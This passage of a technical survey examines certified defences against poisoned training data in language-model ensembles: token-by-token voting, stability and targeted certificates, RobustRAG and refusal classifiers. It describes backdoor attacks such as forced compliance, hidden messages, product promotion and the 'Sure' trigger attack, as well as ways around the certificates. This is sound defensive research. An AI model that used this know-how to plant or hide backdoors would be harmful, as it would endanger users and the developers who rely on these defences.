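Coordinated sampling removes the disagreement that comes from separate draws. It also helps with what Cohen and colleagues call diversity within the models, where each model could produce several wordings and the models only need to produce the same one. It does little about diversity across models, where each model has learned only its own wording or gives it a much higher probability than the alternatives.

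Suppose the 20 models fall into four groups of five, and each group gives a probability of 0.97 to its own wording of the answer about boiling water and 0.01 to each of the other three. The distance between models from different groups is 0.96, and by the exact formula they agree only about 3% of the time. Most draws give each wording about five votes, much as greedy decoding would.

Cohen and colleagues expect that shared numbers can handle nearly all the variety in wording. Their voters are copies of a single model with different prompts, so they can all produce the same phrasings of an answer. Shard models that a defender fine-tunes separately can differ more in how they phrase answers. When they do, the defender needs a rule that counts different wordings as the same answer to keep the votes from splitting.

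## Voting on one token at a time

Shard models that would start a sentence differently can often still agree on how to continue it. Lockstep decoding therefore holds a separate vote for every token. The shard models first vote on the token that follows the prompt. The system appends the winner to every model's context, including those of the models that voted for something else, and the models vote again. This repeats until the end-of-text token wins.

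In the boiling-water example, the first vote splits 6–5–5–4 between "Water", "It", "At" and "100". Once "Water" wins, all 20 models have to continue from it, and they may well vote 20–0 for each of "boils", "at", "100" and "°C". The disagreement about wording makes one vote close instead of ruining the whole answer. Lockstep decoding also stops the attack in which five corrupted models pushed through "Water boils at 90 °C." They can help "Water" win, but at the number, 15 models vote for "100" and only 5 for "90".

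Privacy researchers have used the same loop. *Submix* (2022) describes a version in which language models trained on separate parts of a private corpus each vote for their most likely next token, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that their 128 models were unanimous on most tokens, though any two of them shared many training records.

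### Why every earlier token matters

One poisoned record can change the second token of the answer, even though the 20–0 vote for "boils" seems to certify that token against nine. If the record moves a single first-round vote from "Water" to "At", then "At" wins by 6 to 5, and the second token becomes "100". The models voted 20–0 for "boils" as the token after "Water", so that vote doesn't apply when the answer starts with "At".

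Ghitu and Wicker illustrate this with a laboratory instruction that begins "Add 2.3g of CuSO4". A certificate for the digits in "2.3g" assumes that the text before them is fixed, so it is unsound if an attacker can change "Add" to "Pipette".

The solution is to certify the earlier tokens too. Let y₁, y₂, …, y_L be the first L tokens that the ensemble produces for prompt x, and let r_i be the certified budget of the vote on token i, given x and the tokens before it. If r is no larger than any of r₁, …, r_L, then no attacker with budget r can change any of the L tokens. The proof is by induction:

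1. The models vote on the first token after reading only the prompt, which doesn't depend on the training data. The majority-vote theorem therefore applies directly, and y₁ stays the same.
2. Suppose the first i − 1 tokens stay the same. Then the poisoned ensemble votes on token i with exactly the same context as before. At most r shard models can change their votes, and the lead is at least 2r + 1, so y_i stays the same too.

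Applying step 2 repeatedly extends the result from the first token to the L-th. The budget for the whole opening is therefore

min(r₁, r₂, …, r_L)

The attacker doesn't have to divide the r records among the tokens, since a corrupted shard model can cast a bad vote at every position. But r records can corrupt at most r models, however long the text is. Longer texts get weaker certificates only because they have more chances of a close vote.

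Ghitu and Wicker arrive at the same minimum, but in their short proof they mostly argue the converse, that an attacker who can change the weakest token can change the text. This shows that the budget can't be larger than the minimum, while the induction shows that it can't be smaller.

### The stability horizon

A stability certificate for the first L tokens is a proof that

F_D′(x)[1:L] = F_D(x)[1:L] for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r

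where [1:L] means the first L tokens of the output. The stability horizon is the largest L for which this proof succeeds at a given r. For example, 20 shard models might vote as follows on an instruction for a nurse:

| Winning token | Votes, winner–runner-up | Budget of this vote | Budget of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 18–2 | 7 | 7 |
| the | 20–0 | 9 | 7 |
| vaccine | 17–3 | 6 | 6 |
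| between | 12–8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20–0 | 9 | 1 |

The horizon is at least five tokens at r = 1, three at r = 5, two at r = 7 and zero at r = 9. The temperature matters most here, and all the models agree on it, but the certificate covers it against only one poisoned record because eight models would have written something other than "between".

Even a few close votes keep the horizon short. If each vote independently had a 90% chance of a sufficient lead, the average horizon would be nine tokens, and only about one 100-token response in 38,000 would be certified in full.

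### What Ghitu and Wicker measured

Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset about helpful and harmless answers, into 20 parts. They used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of a pretrained model on each part, and did this for OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. Each copy trained for 250 steps, so the 20 together trained for as many steps as the single model they were compared with. The certificates cover only poisoned preference data.

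The average stability horizons, in tokens, were:

| Model | Voting rule | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 7 | r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain vote | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain vote | 5.75 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 8.31 | 5.92 | 3.18 | 1.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain vote | 6.30 | 3.46 | 2.08 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
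| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 7.96 | 7.67 | 4.52 | 2.68 | 1.30 |

Even against a single poisoned record, the plain vote certifies only about six tokens, or half a sentence. At r = 9, the vote must be unanimous, or 19–1 with a favorable tie rule. The vote on the first token met this condition on 45.5% of prompts for OLMo-1B and 9.6% for Gemma2-2B. OLMo-1B's average horizon at r = 9 was 0.50 tokens across all prompts, so its certified openings averaged only about 1.1 tokens.

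To see how the run-off helps, suppose the votes are 12, 5 and 3. The plain lead of 7 certifies three records. If the three models that voted for the third token prefer the leader to the runner-up, the run-off is 15–5, and the lead of 10 certifies four. Rezaei and colleagues also have to rule out two less direct attacks. An attacker could push the leader out of the top two in the first round, or lift a third token past the runner-up and then past the leader. The certificate is limited by whichever attack needs the fewest poisoned records.

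The run-off raised the certified share of OLMo-1B's first tokens at r = 5 from 70.2% to 96.3%, but added less than 5 percentage points for images. The gain may have been larger for tokens because different wordings spread the first-round votes over more candidates.

The run-off result at r = 1 looks too good, though, because all three models kept their first token on exactly 100% of prompts. Rezaei and colleagues define a certificate as the number of records an attack needs to change the output, which is always at least one, whereas r in the plain vote is the number of poisoned records that cannot change it. If Ghitu and Wicker put both numbers in the same column, every run-off result overstates robustness by one record. The run-off would still be better, since its 96.3% at r = 5 would then apply to r = 4, and the plain vote gets only 83.2% even at r = 3.

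They also certified prompts in batches of 100. An attacker has to use the same r corrupted models against the whole batch, and the best set for one prompt is often not the best for another. Batching lengthened OLMo-1B's average horizon from 6.14 to 7.28 tokens at r = 1, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 at r = 9. A batch certificate proves how many prompts keep their output but not which ones, so a system can't attach it to an individual answer.

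### Do sampled votes fit the proof?

Levine and Feizi's proof requires deterministic votes, but Ghitu and Wicker's shard models sampled at a temperature of 0.25. As with coordinated sampling, the induction still works if the defender fixes the random numbers without using the training data. Each model can have its own numbers, since sharing them only makes the models agree more often.

Ghitu and Wicker don't mention fixing the draws, but their first-token results still provide an estimate of how often a draw gives a sufficient lead. For OLMo-1B at r = 1, this happened 94.6% of the time, so by the bound for sampled output, one poisoned record could raise the probability of a bad first token by about 5 percentage points on average.

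The main text of their paper describes models that vote on each token in sequence, but an appendix says each model generates its answer to a prompt only once and the answers are then stored. This is hard to reconcile with lockstep decoding, where a model can't write its answer in advance because each token depends on the previous vote. If they compared stored answers position by position, "boils" in the water example would get 11 votes instead of 20, since the models that began with "At" or "100" would be further along in their sentences. The reported horizons would then probably be shorter than real lockstep decoding can achieve.

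### Falling back when the vote is close

Almost two years earlier, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, certified a similar loop against a different attack. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, and an attacker may have written some of them. Their defense, RobustRAG, has one version that extracts keywords and another, called secure decoding, that works on tokens:

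1. The same model reads each retrieved passage in a separate prompt, together with the answer so far.
2. The system adds up the resulting next-token probabilities over all the passages.
3. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, the system appends it.
4. Otherwise, the system appends the token that the model predicts without any passages.

A malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. Suppose there is one such passage, η is 4, and g is the leading token's margin over the runner-up, counting only the clean passages. If g is above 5, the system always picks the leading token. If g is 3 or less, it always uses the prediction made without passages. For values in between, the attacker can choose which of those two tokens appears but can't introduce a third.

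To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues follow both branches wherever the attacker has this choice, producing a tree of all the texts the attacker could cause. The certificate is the score of the worst text, so it guarantees the answer's quality rather than its exact wording. Scoring requires a reference answer, so this certificate works on a benchmark but not for a live user. When a tree had more than 1,000 texts, Xiang and colleagues sometimes scored a random 100 of them, which estimates the worst score without proving it.

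They tested RobustRAG with ten passages from Google Search, one of them malicious, and used greedy decoding. On short questions from the RealtimeQA dataset, Mistral-7B answered 69% correctly with ordinary retrieval, with none certified. With secure decoding, it answered 62% correctly when there was no attack, and 37% were certified. For short biographies, GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 100. These are the results with η = 4:

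| Model | No passages | Ordinary retrieval | Secure decoding, no attack | Secure decoding, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 78.4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

Llama2-7B's certified score is more than twice its score without web pages. But Mistral-7B's certified score is lower than its score without web pages, and malicious pages can't affect a model that uses none. A fallback can give a system a strong certificate just because the system uses it most of the time.

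Later work moved away from this design. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on RobustRAG, write that the design loses information and struggles with complex answers. *ReliabilityRAG*, their paper, instead filters out documents that contradict the majority. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to the amount of computation needed to run the model many times, so *PRA-RAG* combines numerical representations of the passages before the model writes anything.

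### What to fall back on when the training data is suspect

RobustRAG can safely fall back on the model without retrieved passages because the attacker controls only those passages. If the training data could be poisoned, the fallback would need to be a model that was not trained on the untrusted records. The pretrained base model can serve as the fallback if all the untrusted records are in the fine-tuning data.

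The system could then append the winning token when its lead is at least 2r + 1, and the base model's token otherwise. This would give a guarantee for the entire response, though not a stability certificate. If at most r records are poisoned, every token is one that either the clean ensemble or the base model would have chosen in the same context. The attacker can still affect which of the two supplies a token when a vote is close. With 20 close votes, there could be about a million different texts, and some might combine the two models' choices badly.

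The base model is also usually worse at the task, since the purpose of fine-tuning is to improve it. In a separate experiment on choosing the right software tool, Ghitu and Wicker got 67% accuracy from an ensemble of fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B models and 40% from the model before fine-tuning. For backdoor B, falling back to the base model could be dangerous, because a base model with no safety training may comply with harmful requests.

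Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, test a softer version of this idea. They fine-tune one model on each supplier's data, then have the models generate a single text together. At each token, the system compares each model's probabilities with the base model's. If all the models have raised a token's probability, the system keeps the smallest increase, and if all have lowered it, the smallest decrease. If they disagree on the direction, the system uses the base model's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the base model gives a token 0.10 and three fine-tuned models give it 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Before rescaling, the token gets 0.15. It would get 0.10 if the third model had left its probability unchanged.

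In one experiment, the training data taught the useful skill of recognizing what a user wants, but some of it also taught bad medical advice. Narang and colleagues trained a new model on the text that this procedure generated. The new model recognized the user's intent in 86% to 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the base model. It gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of its answers, even when three of the four models had learned from bad medical data. This result isn't a certificate, and the method worked partly because the base model already had little of the unwanted behavior. If the attacker may have poisoned the pretraining data, the base model isn't a safe fallback, and the defender needs a model from another source.

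### Stability against the five backdoors

Within its budget, a stability certificate rules out all five test backdoors on the tokens it covers, even backdoor E, whose bad outputs the defender can't define. But an attacker can place the bad output after the certified tokens. Gibberish (backdoor A) can begin at the seventh token, and the name of a favored company (backdoor D) can appear anywhere in a response. A security flaw (backdoor C) usually comes well after the first line of code. Backdoor E, which hides one bit in each token, could start its message after the first few tokens. The certificate is most useful against backdoor B, because the first words of a response often determine whether the model refuses. Ghitu and Wicker measure the first token separately for this reason, noting that jailbreaks work by turning an opening like "Sorry" into "Sure". However, a response can open with "I'm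 sorry, but" and then comply with the request.

A short horizon doesn't show that an attack would succeed, either. In the water example, the certified budget is zero although every answer is correct. Ghitu and Wicker give two cleaning tips, one that begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water, and one that begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which is dangerous. A stability certificate fails as soon as an attacker could change "You" to "To", although either word could begin a safe answer. The user needs to know whether the attacker can get the ensemble to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

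## Certifying that a particular text cannot be induced

A targeted certificate is a proof that poisoning can't make the ensemble produce one named output t, whatever else it changes:

F_D′(x) ≠ t for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r

Ghitu and Wicker, who introduced this guarantee for text, call it validity. It no longer counts as a failure if poisoning could change an answer's first word from "You" to "To". In the boiling-water example, the votes split 6–5–5–4 among four correct wordings, so the stability budget is zero. But "Water boils at 90 °C" has no votes, and an attacker would have to corrupt at least four models to make it win. A targeted certificate against that sentence therefore covers three poisoned records.

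### Counting the votes a target needs

Suppose 20 shard models vote on the next word of a cleaning tip that so far reads "Use bleach and". Nine vote for "water", six for "warm", three for "cold" and two for "ammonia". The lead is 3, so the majority-vote certificate of Levine and Feizi guarantees that "water" still wins if one training record is changed. Two changed records could move two votes from "water" to "warm", which would then win 8–7, but this change to the text would be harmless.

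Ghitu and Wicker use an algorithm called Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) to compute how many records it takes to make "ammonia" win. TPA simulates the attack that needs the fewest records, which repeatedly moves a vote from the leading rival to the target.

| Votes moved | "water" | "warm" | "cold" | "ammonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
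| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

After four moves "ammonia" ties for first place. The attacker can take the fourth vote from either leader, and so can choose which one to tie with. If the tie rule favors "ammonia" over at least one of them, four records are enough and the certificate covers three. Otherwise the attack needs five records and the certificate covers four.

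In general, if the target starts with v_t votes and each rival j with v_j, then k moved votes are enough for an outright win when

Σ_j max(0, v_j − (v_t + k − 1)) ≤ k

The left side is the number of votes the attacker must take from rivals to bring them all below the target. For k = 4 it is 4 + 1 = 5, which is too many, and for k = 5 it is 3.

Rezaei and colleagues had already developed a pairwise version, called a 1v1 certificate, for their run-off election. It bounds the number of poisoned records that one label needs to beat one other label. In the example, "ammonia" needs four to beat "water" alone. But if all four votes are taken from "water", "warm" still has 6, so "ammonia" may need a fifth to win, which TPA accounts for by considering all the rivals at once.

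The formula in Ghitu and Wicker's paper seems to be missing a final subtraction. It returns the number of votes the target ends up with instead of the number that had to move. For the votes above, it gives 6 instead of 4. The two numbers agree when the target starts with no votes. But if the votes were 9, 8 and 3 and the target had the 8, moving one vote would be enough for it to win, while the printed formula gives 9.

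A correct count is a safe lower bound because it assumes that one bad record gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, consider guarantees overly conservative when they treat the shard models as black boxes. Their work is limited to attacks that change only labels.

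### From one token to a whole string

To exclude a string, Ghitu and Wicker test each of its tokens with the earlier ones already in place. For "mix bleach with ammonia", they would ask how many records it takes to make "mix" the first token, then how many to make "bleach" win after "mix", and so on. Call these numbers k₁, k₂, …, k_L. They might be:

| Text already in place | Target token | Records needed |
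|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | mix | 6 |
| mix | bleach | 4 |
| mix bleach | with | 0 |
| mix bleach with | ammonia | 8 |

The third number is zero because "with" is what most models would write there anyway.

Under lockstep decoding, where the models vote on one token at a time, the full string appears only if the poisoned ensemble picks "mix" after the prompt, "bleach" after "mix", and so on to the end. The same poisoned dataset has to win all four votes. With seven records the attacker can't win the last one, so the string can't appear. An attack therefore needs at least

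max(k₁, k₂, …, k_L)

records, which is 8 here, and the certificate covers 7. The true requirement may be higher, because the best models to corrupt for one vote may not be the best for another.

Ghitu and Wicker use the minimum instead of the maximum. The minimum is right for stability, where changing any single token breaks the guarantee. For a target string, it is sound but very weak. In the example the minimum is zero, so it would certify nothing, even though seven poisoned records provably can't produce the string. This matters in practice because nearly every English sentence has at least one predictable word like "with".

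The proof also covers the string only at the start of the response. In Ghitu and Wicker's example of a dangerous tip, the phrase about bleach and ammonia comes after the words "To sanitize the counter-top you should". The defender has to add those words to the context and count again to exclude the phrase there. Each different opening needs its own certificate, and the number of possible openings is unlimited.

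### Tool calls

An AI agent often acts by calling tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. To call a tool, it writes the tool's name in a fixed format. Ghitu and Wicker restricted Toucan, a dataset of agent tasks, to its 150 most common tools, which left 50,000 training examples. They split these into 500 shards of 100 examples and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each shard.

The median certified budget was 249 records, or 0.5% of the training set. This is about the highest budget that a vote among 500 models can certify, so on half of the test cases the models were unanimous or very nearly unanimous. When only the last three layers of each copy were trained, which takes less compute, the median budget fell to 163 and accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, still above the 40% of the model without fine-tuning.

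No shard had room for even one example of each tool, so this much agreement is impressive. The method needs votes that match exactly, which is possible here because two models that choose the same tool write the same name. The developer also knows the full list of tools in advance and can say which would be dangerous for a given request. In prose, two models can give the same answer in different words, and the developer cannot list every possible response in advance or say which would be dangerous.

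But the experiment doesn't test what is new about TPA. Ghitu and Wicker treated every other tool as a forbidden target. Excluding all of them amounts to proving that the choice of tool stays the same, and the ordinary majority-vote certificate would give the same budget. The ensemble also picked the wrong tool in a third of cases, and proving that poisoning can't change those choices is of little use.

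The targeted certificate would help more with a single dangerous tool. Suppose 260 of the 500 models vote to read a file, 180 vote to search for one, the other 60 spread their votes among other harmless tools, and none votes to delete the file. Reading leads by 80 votes, so the ordinary certificate covers 39 records. An attacker who wants the deletion must take votes from both leading tools, which requires at least 147 records, so the targeted certificate covers 146.

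A much simpler defense for a named string is also available: block it. A filter that blocks "mix bleach with ammonia" works against any number of poisoned records and takes very little computation. But it also blocks "Never mix bleach with ammonia." Similarly, blocking every call to a payment service would make the service useless to the agent. Targeted certificates make the most sense for outputs like these, which are fine in answer to some prompts and harmful in answer to others.

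The experiment measured only the choice of tool, but a tool call usually has arguments too. The agent might correctly call the payment service but send the money to the attacker's account. If the account has to come from a short list of saved payees, the models can vote on it just as they vote on the tool. An email the agent writes is free text, so the votes split.

### Unsafe responses after preference training

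Ghitu and Wicker also tested targeted certificates on the three models they had trained on HH-RLHF, again with 20 shards. Many prompts in that dataset come with a helpful but possibly unsafe response and a harmless one. They used the unsafe response as the target. The models were unlikely to write it word for word, so at each position Ghitu and Wicker put the preceding part of the unsafe response into the context and checked whether an attacker could make its next token win.

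| Model | Measure | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 7 | r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | First token excluded | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 82.6% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | First token excluded | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | First token excluded | 100% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 72.6% | 38.6% |
| OLMo-1B | Horizon (tokens) | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | Horizon (tokens) | 20.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
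| Qwen1.5-4B | Horizon (tokens) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 8.6 |

At r = 5, the plain vote had kept OLMo-1B's first token fixed on only 70.2% of prompts, so excluding a particular token looks much easier than keeping the winning one. At r = 9, the advantage is small, 54.8% against 45.5%, because both guarantees then require a nearly unanimous vote. Part of the difference may come from the sampling temperature, which was 0.15 here and 0.25 in the stability tests.

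These targeted horizons are much longer than the stability horizons of one to six tokens, but they measure something different. The paper defines the targeted horizon as the last position in the unsafe response where the attacker can't make the response's exact token win the vote, so the attacker may be able to win some earlier positions. If even one token can't win, the ensemble can't produce the whole response word for word. When that token is the first, the later positions still matter if somebody else supplies the opening, for example a user who writes the first line of the unsafe answer and asks the model to continue.

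The first-token results at small budgets may be too high. A score of 100% at r = 1 means that the ensemble never opened with the same token as the unsafe response on any test prompt, which is surprising because so many chat responses open with "I" or "You". The formula as printed would produce scores like this, because it gives a budget of 20 even to a target that already has all 20 votes, when the correct budget is zero. If the experiments used that formula, the table overstates the protection, most of all where the unsafe token was already popular.

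### One budget for many prompts

The batch certificates for stability are stronger because an attacker has to use the same corrupted models on every prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) used this constraint in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* to get stronger guarantees for a whole test set. They used an optimization program to search for the set of corrupted models that changes the most predictions at once, then subtracted the number of changed predictions from the size of the test set.

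A small example from Ooi, in *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a thesis that Wicker supervised, shows where the gain comes from. Three models classify three images, and the attacker can corrupt one model. Each image gets two correct votes and one wrong one, and a different model is wrong each time:

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
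| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | right |

The attacker can flip any one of these images, so separate certificates cover none of them. But corrupting model 1 flips only images 1 and 3, because model 1 was already wrong about image 2. Corrupting either of the other two models also leaves one image unflipped. The joint certificate therefore guarantees that at least one of the three images will not be flipped.

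Ghitu and Wicker adapt this to text as a multi-turn certificate. In their example, a user gets the dangerous cleaning tip and asks "Are you sure?", so the attacker has to make the model give the bad advice in both answers. The example is slightly odd, since a user who doesn't ask is already in danger. The optimization also treats the prompts as fixed, but in a real conversation the second prompt contains the first answer, which poisoning may have changed.

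For a backdoor, the bigger problem is that the attacker chooses which prompts stay safe. Suppose a certificate guarantees that 95 of 100 prompts stay safe. If one of the 100 contains the trigger, the attacker can use the whole poisoning budget on that prompt and leave the other 99 alone, so the backdoor works without violating the guarantee. In the example with three images, the attacker can flip whichever one matters most. Chen and colleagues note that with a test set of one input, their certificate is the same as the ordinary one, so a single triggered prompt gets no extra protection. Ooi leaves backdoors out of the analysis.

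The program that Ghitu and Wicker print also has two mistakes. It maximizes

A = (1/N) Σ_i 1[τ_i ≤ Σ_j ψ_j^(i)]

where N is the number of prompts, τ_i is the margin that the attacker has to overcome on prompt i, and ψ_j^(i) is how much of it corrupting model j removes. The bracket equals 1 when the attack on prompt i succeeds, so A is the largest share of prompts that the attacker can change. Yet their theorem promises that at least N · A prompts keep their safe output. If an attacker could change 90 of 100 prompts, the theorem would guarantee that 90 stay safe, when the right number is 10. The correct guarantee is N · (1 − A), as in the original method of Chen and colleagues. The reported results fall as r grows, while A can only rise, so the experiments probably used the correct version.

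The second mistake could matter more. The program assigns each model a threshold, the number of poisoned records needed to corrupt it. The threshold is 1 for models that already vote for the target and one more than the attacker's entire budget for all others. This is backwards, since the attacker gains nothing by corrupting a model that already votes for the target, as Ghitu and Wicker explain in their proof. With the thresholds as printed, hardly any attack can succeed, so nearly every prompt looks safe.

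The reported results do look like that. At r = 9, the multi-turn certificate raises the share of excluded first tokens from 54.8% to 99.0% for OLMo-1B and from 26.2% to 95.5% for Gemma2-2B. Chen and colleagues instead found that the gain shrank as r grew. In their test with 20 models on bank marketing data, the joint calculation cut the number of predictions an attacker could change by 30% at r = 1, but by less than 5% at r = 5. There are 20 ways to corrupt one model out of 20 and 15,504 ways to corrupt five, so an attacker with a bigger budget can more easily find a set that works on most inputs. The gain in Ghitu and Wicker's stability tests also nearly vanished at r = 9, even though the same reversed thresholds appear in that program. The error may therefore be only in the printed text, but the multi-turn numbers for targeted certificates still need to be rerun before anyone relies on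 them.

### Paraphrases and the five backdoors

Even a perfect certificate against a sentence doesn't cover its paraphrases. An attacker who can't get "mix bleach with ammonia" may settle for "combine ammonia and bleach" or "add some bleach to your ammonia". If a list of strings is forbidden, the attacker can aim for whichever one needs the fewest poisoned records, so the list is no harder to attack than that string. The list also grows quickly. A set of instructions with ten places where any of three words would do has 59,049 wordings, even without reordering the sentences.

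Showing that a word can't win the first vote helps somewhat, because it rules out every response that begins with that word. For backdoor B, where the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, ruling out "Sure" removes one common opening. But compliance can also start with "Here", "First" or "Step", or with "I", which also opens many refusals.

This approach works no better for the other test backdoors. No list of forbidden strings can cover the random gibberish of backdoor A, the rewritable flaws of backdoor C or the secret code of backdoor E. Backdoor D is also difficult, even though "Tesla" is a short fixed string, because the name can appear anywhere in a response, after any wording, and a response can favor the company by disparaging its competitors without mentioning Tesla.

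The method fits a sixth kind of backdoor much better, in which the trigger makes an agent call a particular tool. Even there, a targeted certificate is mainly useful for predicting the effect of future training data. For example, it can show that retraining with up to 100 new records from an untrusted supplier can't produce a particular call on a particular prompt. If the data is already poisoned and a user sends a triggered prompt, the output itself shows whether the ensemble calls the dangerous tool, and if it does, there is nothing to certify. To protect a live system, the developer can instead require a minimum stability budget before any payment goes through, much as in Ghitu and Wicker's finance assistant.

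Neither approach works for backdoor B when the answer is prose, because two harmful answers both comply with the request but rarely share their wording.

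## Certifying refusal, toxicity and other yes-or-no properties

A classifier can often detect whether an answer complies with a harmful request, however the answer is worded. Shard models can therefore vote on a predicate, a yes-or-no property of a response such as "is a refusal" or "is toxic". Because the vote has only two labels, the majority-vote certificate applies again.

Each shard model writes its own full answer. A classifier h reads each answer together with the prompt and returns 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The system then counts

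V(x) = Σ_i h(x, f_i(x))

where f_i(x) is model i's answer. Each label still depends on only one shard, so the usual counting argument applies, however long the answers are and whether or not any two of them match.

Suppose 20 models receive a request for help with identity theft. Sixteen refuse, each in different words, and four comply. Under exact matching, the certified budget would be zero. Counting votes by label gives 16–4, and this lead of 12 certifies the refusal against five poisoned records, or six if ties count as refusals.

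The defender can also require more models to comply before the system answers. If the threshold is 15, an attacker has to flip 11 more models, so the certificate covers 10 records. But a higher threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to block harmless requests. When all 20 models would answer, corrupting six is enough to force a refusal, compared with ten under the simple majority rule.

Ghitu and Wicker describe validity as keeping the output out of a "predefined harmful set", though their certificates handle only tokens and strings. A classifier can define a much larger set, and researchers already use classifiers this way to measure backdoors. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to label each response yes or no for whether it refuses without a valid reason.

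### From a certified label to a released text

The certificate covers a label, but the user receives text that one of the models has to generate. Suppose 20 models answer a question about electric cars, the classifier labels every answer "not toxic", and that label is certified against up to nine poisoned records. One of the models is poisoned with backdoor D, and its polite answer recommends Tesla. If the system releases that answer, the backdoor has worked even though the certificate is still correct. A refusal can also carry a payload, such as "I can't help with that, but this website can", followed by a link to the attacker's page.

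A developer who only wants the released text to pass the classifier can filter the output of a single model, just as for a forbidden string, and doesn't need a vote. The vote protects the decision whether to answer. Without it, one poisoned model could control that decision by refusing everything or by getting a harmful answer past the filter.

One way to produce the text is to have the models vote on the label first and then let one chosen model write. If the writer is always model 7, a single poisoned record in shard 7 can control the wording. Checking the final text again ensures it has the right label, but the poisoning may still affect the rest of the content.

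The keyword version of RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, avoids this problem in its own setting. It extracts keywords from the separate answers and keeps those that appear in enough of them. A language model then writes the final answer from these keywords, without access to the retrieved passages. Like RobustRAG's fallback, this model is safe only if its own training data is safe too.

The system can instead release a random answer from the majority class. If m answers have the winning label and at most r models are corrupted, the chance that a corrupted model wrote the released answer is at most r/m. With 16 such answers and three corrupted models, this limit is about 19%. If a user asks ten times and the system makes a new random choice each time, the chance of seeing at least one answer from a corrupted model could be as high as 87%.

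The safest design votes only on whether to refuse and returns a fixed sentence, such as "I can't help with that", if refusal wins. No model writes the refusal, so the certificate for the label is also a stability certificate for the entire response. This works only for refusals, because if the models vote to answer, the system still has to produce an answer, and the label's certificate doesn't cover its text.

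| Design | If the models vote to refuse | If the models vote to answer |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes | Certifies the decision but not the wording | Certifies the decision but not the wording |
| Random answer from the majority | Limits the chance of corrupted text to r/m | Limits the chance of corrupted text to r/m |
| Fixed refusal | Certifies the whole response | Certifies the decision but not the wording |

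### Can the system read only the opening?

Having 20 models write full answers just to decide on a refusal takes a lot of compute, but for ordinary chat models the first few words are often enough. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that refusals usually contain their first refusal token within 20 tokens. Training can change this. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

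Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, are harder to judge by their first words. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two such models nearly always began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. A vote on the first token would count these refusals as compliance.

The opening still influences whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave a small reasoning model different first sentences for its chain of thought about identity theft. The model complied almost every time when it began by "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused all 15 times when it began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it. To predict the decision from the opening, a classifier would have to detect a very small difference in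 wording. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually, so the classifier should be applied to the final answer.

Some backdoors train a model only on how to begin a response. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful requests that ended with a trigger word, each paired with the one-word response "Sure". The training data also included refusals to other harmful requests that lacked the trigger, as well as ordinary instructions. None of the training responses was harmful, so a toxicity filter on them would have found nothing.

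About 50 poisoned examples were enough to make the tested Llama models and GPT-3.5 say "Sure" to nearly every new harmful request containing the trigger. The Llama models went on to give a harmful answer in 60% to 80% of cases, but GPT-3.5 stopped after "Sure". The attack on GPT-3.5 therefore succeeded almost always if the predicate is "begins with agreement", but almost never if it is "gives harmful help".

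The threshold of about 50 poisoned examples was similar for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. If it also holds for shards of 1,000 examples, an attacker would need about 550 poisoned examples, 50 in each of 11 shards, to control 11 of the 20 models. The certificate covers at most ten poisoned examples, because it assumes one is enough to control a model.

### When the models sample

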